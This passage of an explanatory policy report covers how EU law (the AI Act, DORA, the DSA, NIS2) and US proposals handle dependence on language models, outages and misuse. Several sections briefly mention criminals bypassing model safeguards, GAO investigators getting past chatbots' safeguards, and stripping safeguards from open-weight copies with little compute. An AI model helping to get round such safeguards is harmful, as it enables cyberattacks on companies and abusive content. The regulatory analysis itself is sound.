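The first three dates come from the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. The amendment set the last two 16 and 12 months later than originally planned because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a copy of the original timetable, shows that the provisions that took effect in August 2025 did not include the article on fines for general-purpose models. So when GAO's investigators got past four chatbots' safeguards in spring 2026,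 the leading providers already had duties in Europe, but the Commission couldn't yet fine them for a breach.

### What financial firms must plan for

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Its rules on suppliers, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, require a firm to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, in case the supplier fails or the service gets worse. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* adds that contracts must cover matters such as continuity of service, the return of data, audits and subcontractors.

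A bank probably needs an exit strategy for a language model that checks payments for fraud, but probably not for one that staff use to polish emails. In the earlier example, if writing to claimants counts as an important function, DORA would require the insurance office that relied on a single model to prepare much as the other office did.

The Act also lets the three European regulators for banking, insurance and securities markets supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA, the securities regulator, explains how they choose these suppliers in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The regulators start with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, then assess how much the financial system relies on each supplier, whether it supports critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. These criteria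 measure dependence much better than computing power or user counts do.

Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and require it to fix weaknesses. If serious problems persist, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. Like the Pentagon, a bank could then be ordered to remove a supplier whose product still works.

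ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical suppliers. They include Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM, which all belong to groups that develop language models, but no company whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors can examine Amazon's part of the service directly but not Anthropic's.

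On 2 December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

Supervision doesn't prevent every outage. Google Cloud failed for hours in October 2026 and Microsoft for 24 hours in November, CNA reports, about a year after both joined the list of supervised suppliers. In the first annual count under DORA, financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025. About 29% of them, or roughly 980, began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.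 The figures cover every kind of technology supplier, so they don't measure dependence on language models.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for yearly outside audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of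 worldwide annual revenue.

It is less clear how far these duties extend to the rest of ChatGPT, since many conversations never search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission's decision doesn't seem to separate search from chat. The DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Much of the misuse in Anthropic's records, such as writing malware, could happen without a web search, so whether the duties cover chat affects how much the DSA can do about it.

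### A model unavailable for three days

Suppose a widely used model is unavailable from Monday to Thursday. A bank uses it to check payments, a hospital to summarise patients' records, and a small translation agency for most of its drafts.

DORA applies to the bank, which should already have a continuity plan and must tell its supervisor if the disruption is major. If the provider isn't on the critical list, supervisors can't inspect it directly and have to work through the bank and its contract with the provider.

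The hospital probably comes under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires organisations in sectors such as health and energy to plan for continuity and manage risks from suppliers. But NIS2 has no equivalent of DORA's list of suppliers that European supervisors examine because so many customers rely on them. The EU was still negotiating changes to NIS2 when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

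The translation agency has little legal protection beyond its contract with the provider. EU rules on switching between cloud services may help it leave, but they don't keep the model running or provide a substitute at short notice.

The AI Act adds little for any of them. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that delays thousands of hospital letters would normally meet none of these conditions, though one that led to a patient's death could. Outages would also be hard to treat as a systemic risk, because a broken data centre isn't a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The DSA's list of risks doesn't mention loss of service.

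### Safeguards that fail

Suppose the model keeps running, but criminals find a way around its safeguards and use it for a month to break into companies' networks. The AI Act covers this much more fully than an outage. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks in the code of practice, so the provider should have tested for them before release and taken steps to reduce the risk. Once the attacks cause serious harm, the provider must report what it knows to the authorities. If a researcher finds the same bypass before anyone exploits it, the provider would still have to reduce the risk but probably wouldn't have a serious incident to report.

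The Commission's AI Office can demand information and test the model. The Commission can then require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If a model is withdrawn because its safeguards failed, customers could lose access to it, possibly permanently. The AI Act doesn't require the provider to help them move to another model first. The bank would have its exit strategy, but the translation agency would be no better prepared than it was for the three-day outage.

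The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) treats financial firms as possible victims of cyberattacks. In a statement on 31 July 2026, the EU's three financial regulators asked firms to improve how they prevent and detect attacks involving advanced AI. According to Mondaq, the statement puts no new legal duties on model developers, although financial firms that are their customers may pass on some of the demands through contracts.

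### Altered copies

These rules mostly don't reach altered open-weight models. The company that first published the model has the same duties as any other provider if the model counts as a systemic risk, and it can assess before release what people might do with the weights. But neither the company nor the Commission can recall the copies.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model right at the threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A good home graphics card can perform roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 6 × 10¹⁶ in ten minutes. Someone could therefore strip out a model's safeguards with less than a fifty-millionth of the computing power that would make them a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ*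 says the aim is to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models, and it adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding. A criminal who uses the altered model still breaks ordinary criminal law, but the police have to find them to enforce it.

The July 2026 amendment deals with bypasses more directly, but only for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system that foreseeably produces such material unless they have reasonable safeguards that withstand foreseeable bypass attempts involving no "significant technical modification". If people bypass the safeguards anyway, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. An open-weight developer can't be expected to fix copies it doesn't control. The amendment also prohibits users from bypassing safeguards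 to make this material, even where the provider can do nothing. No comparable provision covers hacking or weapons.

### Risks that one assessment can miss

Hacker and colleagues argue that both the AI Act and the DSA are too narrow. The AI Act assesses models one at a time and focuses on the most advanced ones, so it can miss errors that several models share. Suppose ten providers each serve a tenth of a country's lenders, and all ten models wrongly reject the same applicants. Each provider would find a fault affecting a tenth of lenders and might assume the applicants could borrow elsewhere, but every lender would turn them down.

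Another objection is to the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. Newer models tend to make fewer factual errors than older ones, so these errors are hard to call specific to the most advanced models, however many people they mislead. A model can also stop counting as a systemic risk when better ones come out, even though its own risks and users haven't changed. The DSA avoids these problems because its rules depend on the size of the platform, but it doesn't cover a model that isn't part of a large platform or search engine.

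When a model is built into a platform, each can make the other's risks worse, as happened with Grok's sexual images on X. Hacker and colleagues want these risks assessed jointly under both laws. They would also remove the AI Act's restriction to the most advanced models and its requirement of an effect on the EU market, but they accept that lawmakers may have practical reasons to impose the heaviest duties on only some providers.

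The amendment partly addresses this by putting the Commission in charge of supervising AI that is built into, or qualifies as, a very large platform or search engine. The DSA risk assessment comes first, and the officials who review it may ask the AI Office for an opinion. But they can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could seriously weaken a joint assessment. The amended Article 51 still relies on high-impact capabilities. In guidelines that Hacker and colleagues criticise, the Commission interprets these as specific to the most advanced models.

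Other scholars give reasons to be careful about broadening the definition of "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo, who worries that the term is already so vague that it leaves officials a great deal of political discretion, and Griffin, who makes a similar complaint about the DSA's open-ended list. A wider definition would cover more risks but make it harder for a company to know what it has to do. For dependence, extending DORA's approach to hospitals and public services would probably work better than widening the AI Act's definition, because DORA already covers who relies on a supplier and whether they could replace it. Shared errors would need a different approach, since a register of contracts can show that ten banks use ten different models but not that all ten make the same mistake.

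The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help a European defence ministry that had to replace a model as the Pentagon did.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They therefore mainly address misuse and other dangerous behaviour. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make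 developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which concerns accidents more than deliberate misuse. None of the main provisions Transformer describes addresses dependence, for example by requiring backup plans or help for customers who lose access to a model, though the MONITOR Act's approval rule would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before anyone relies on it.
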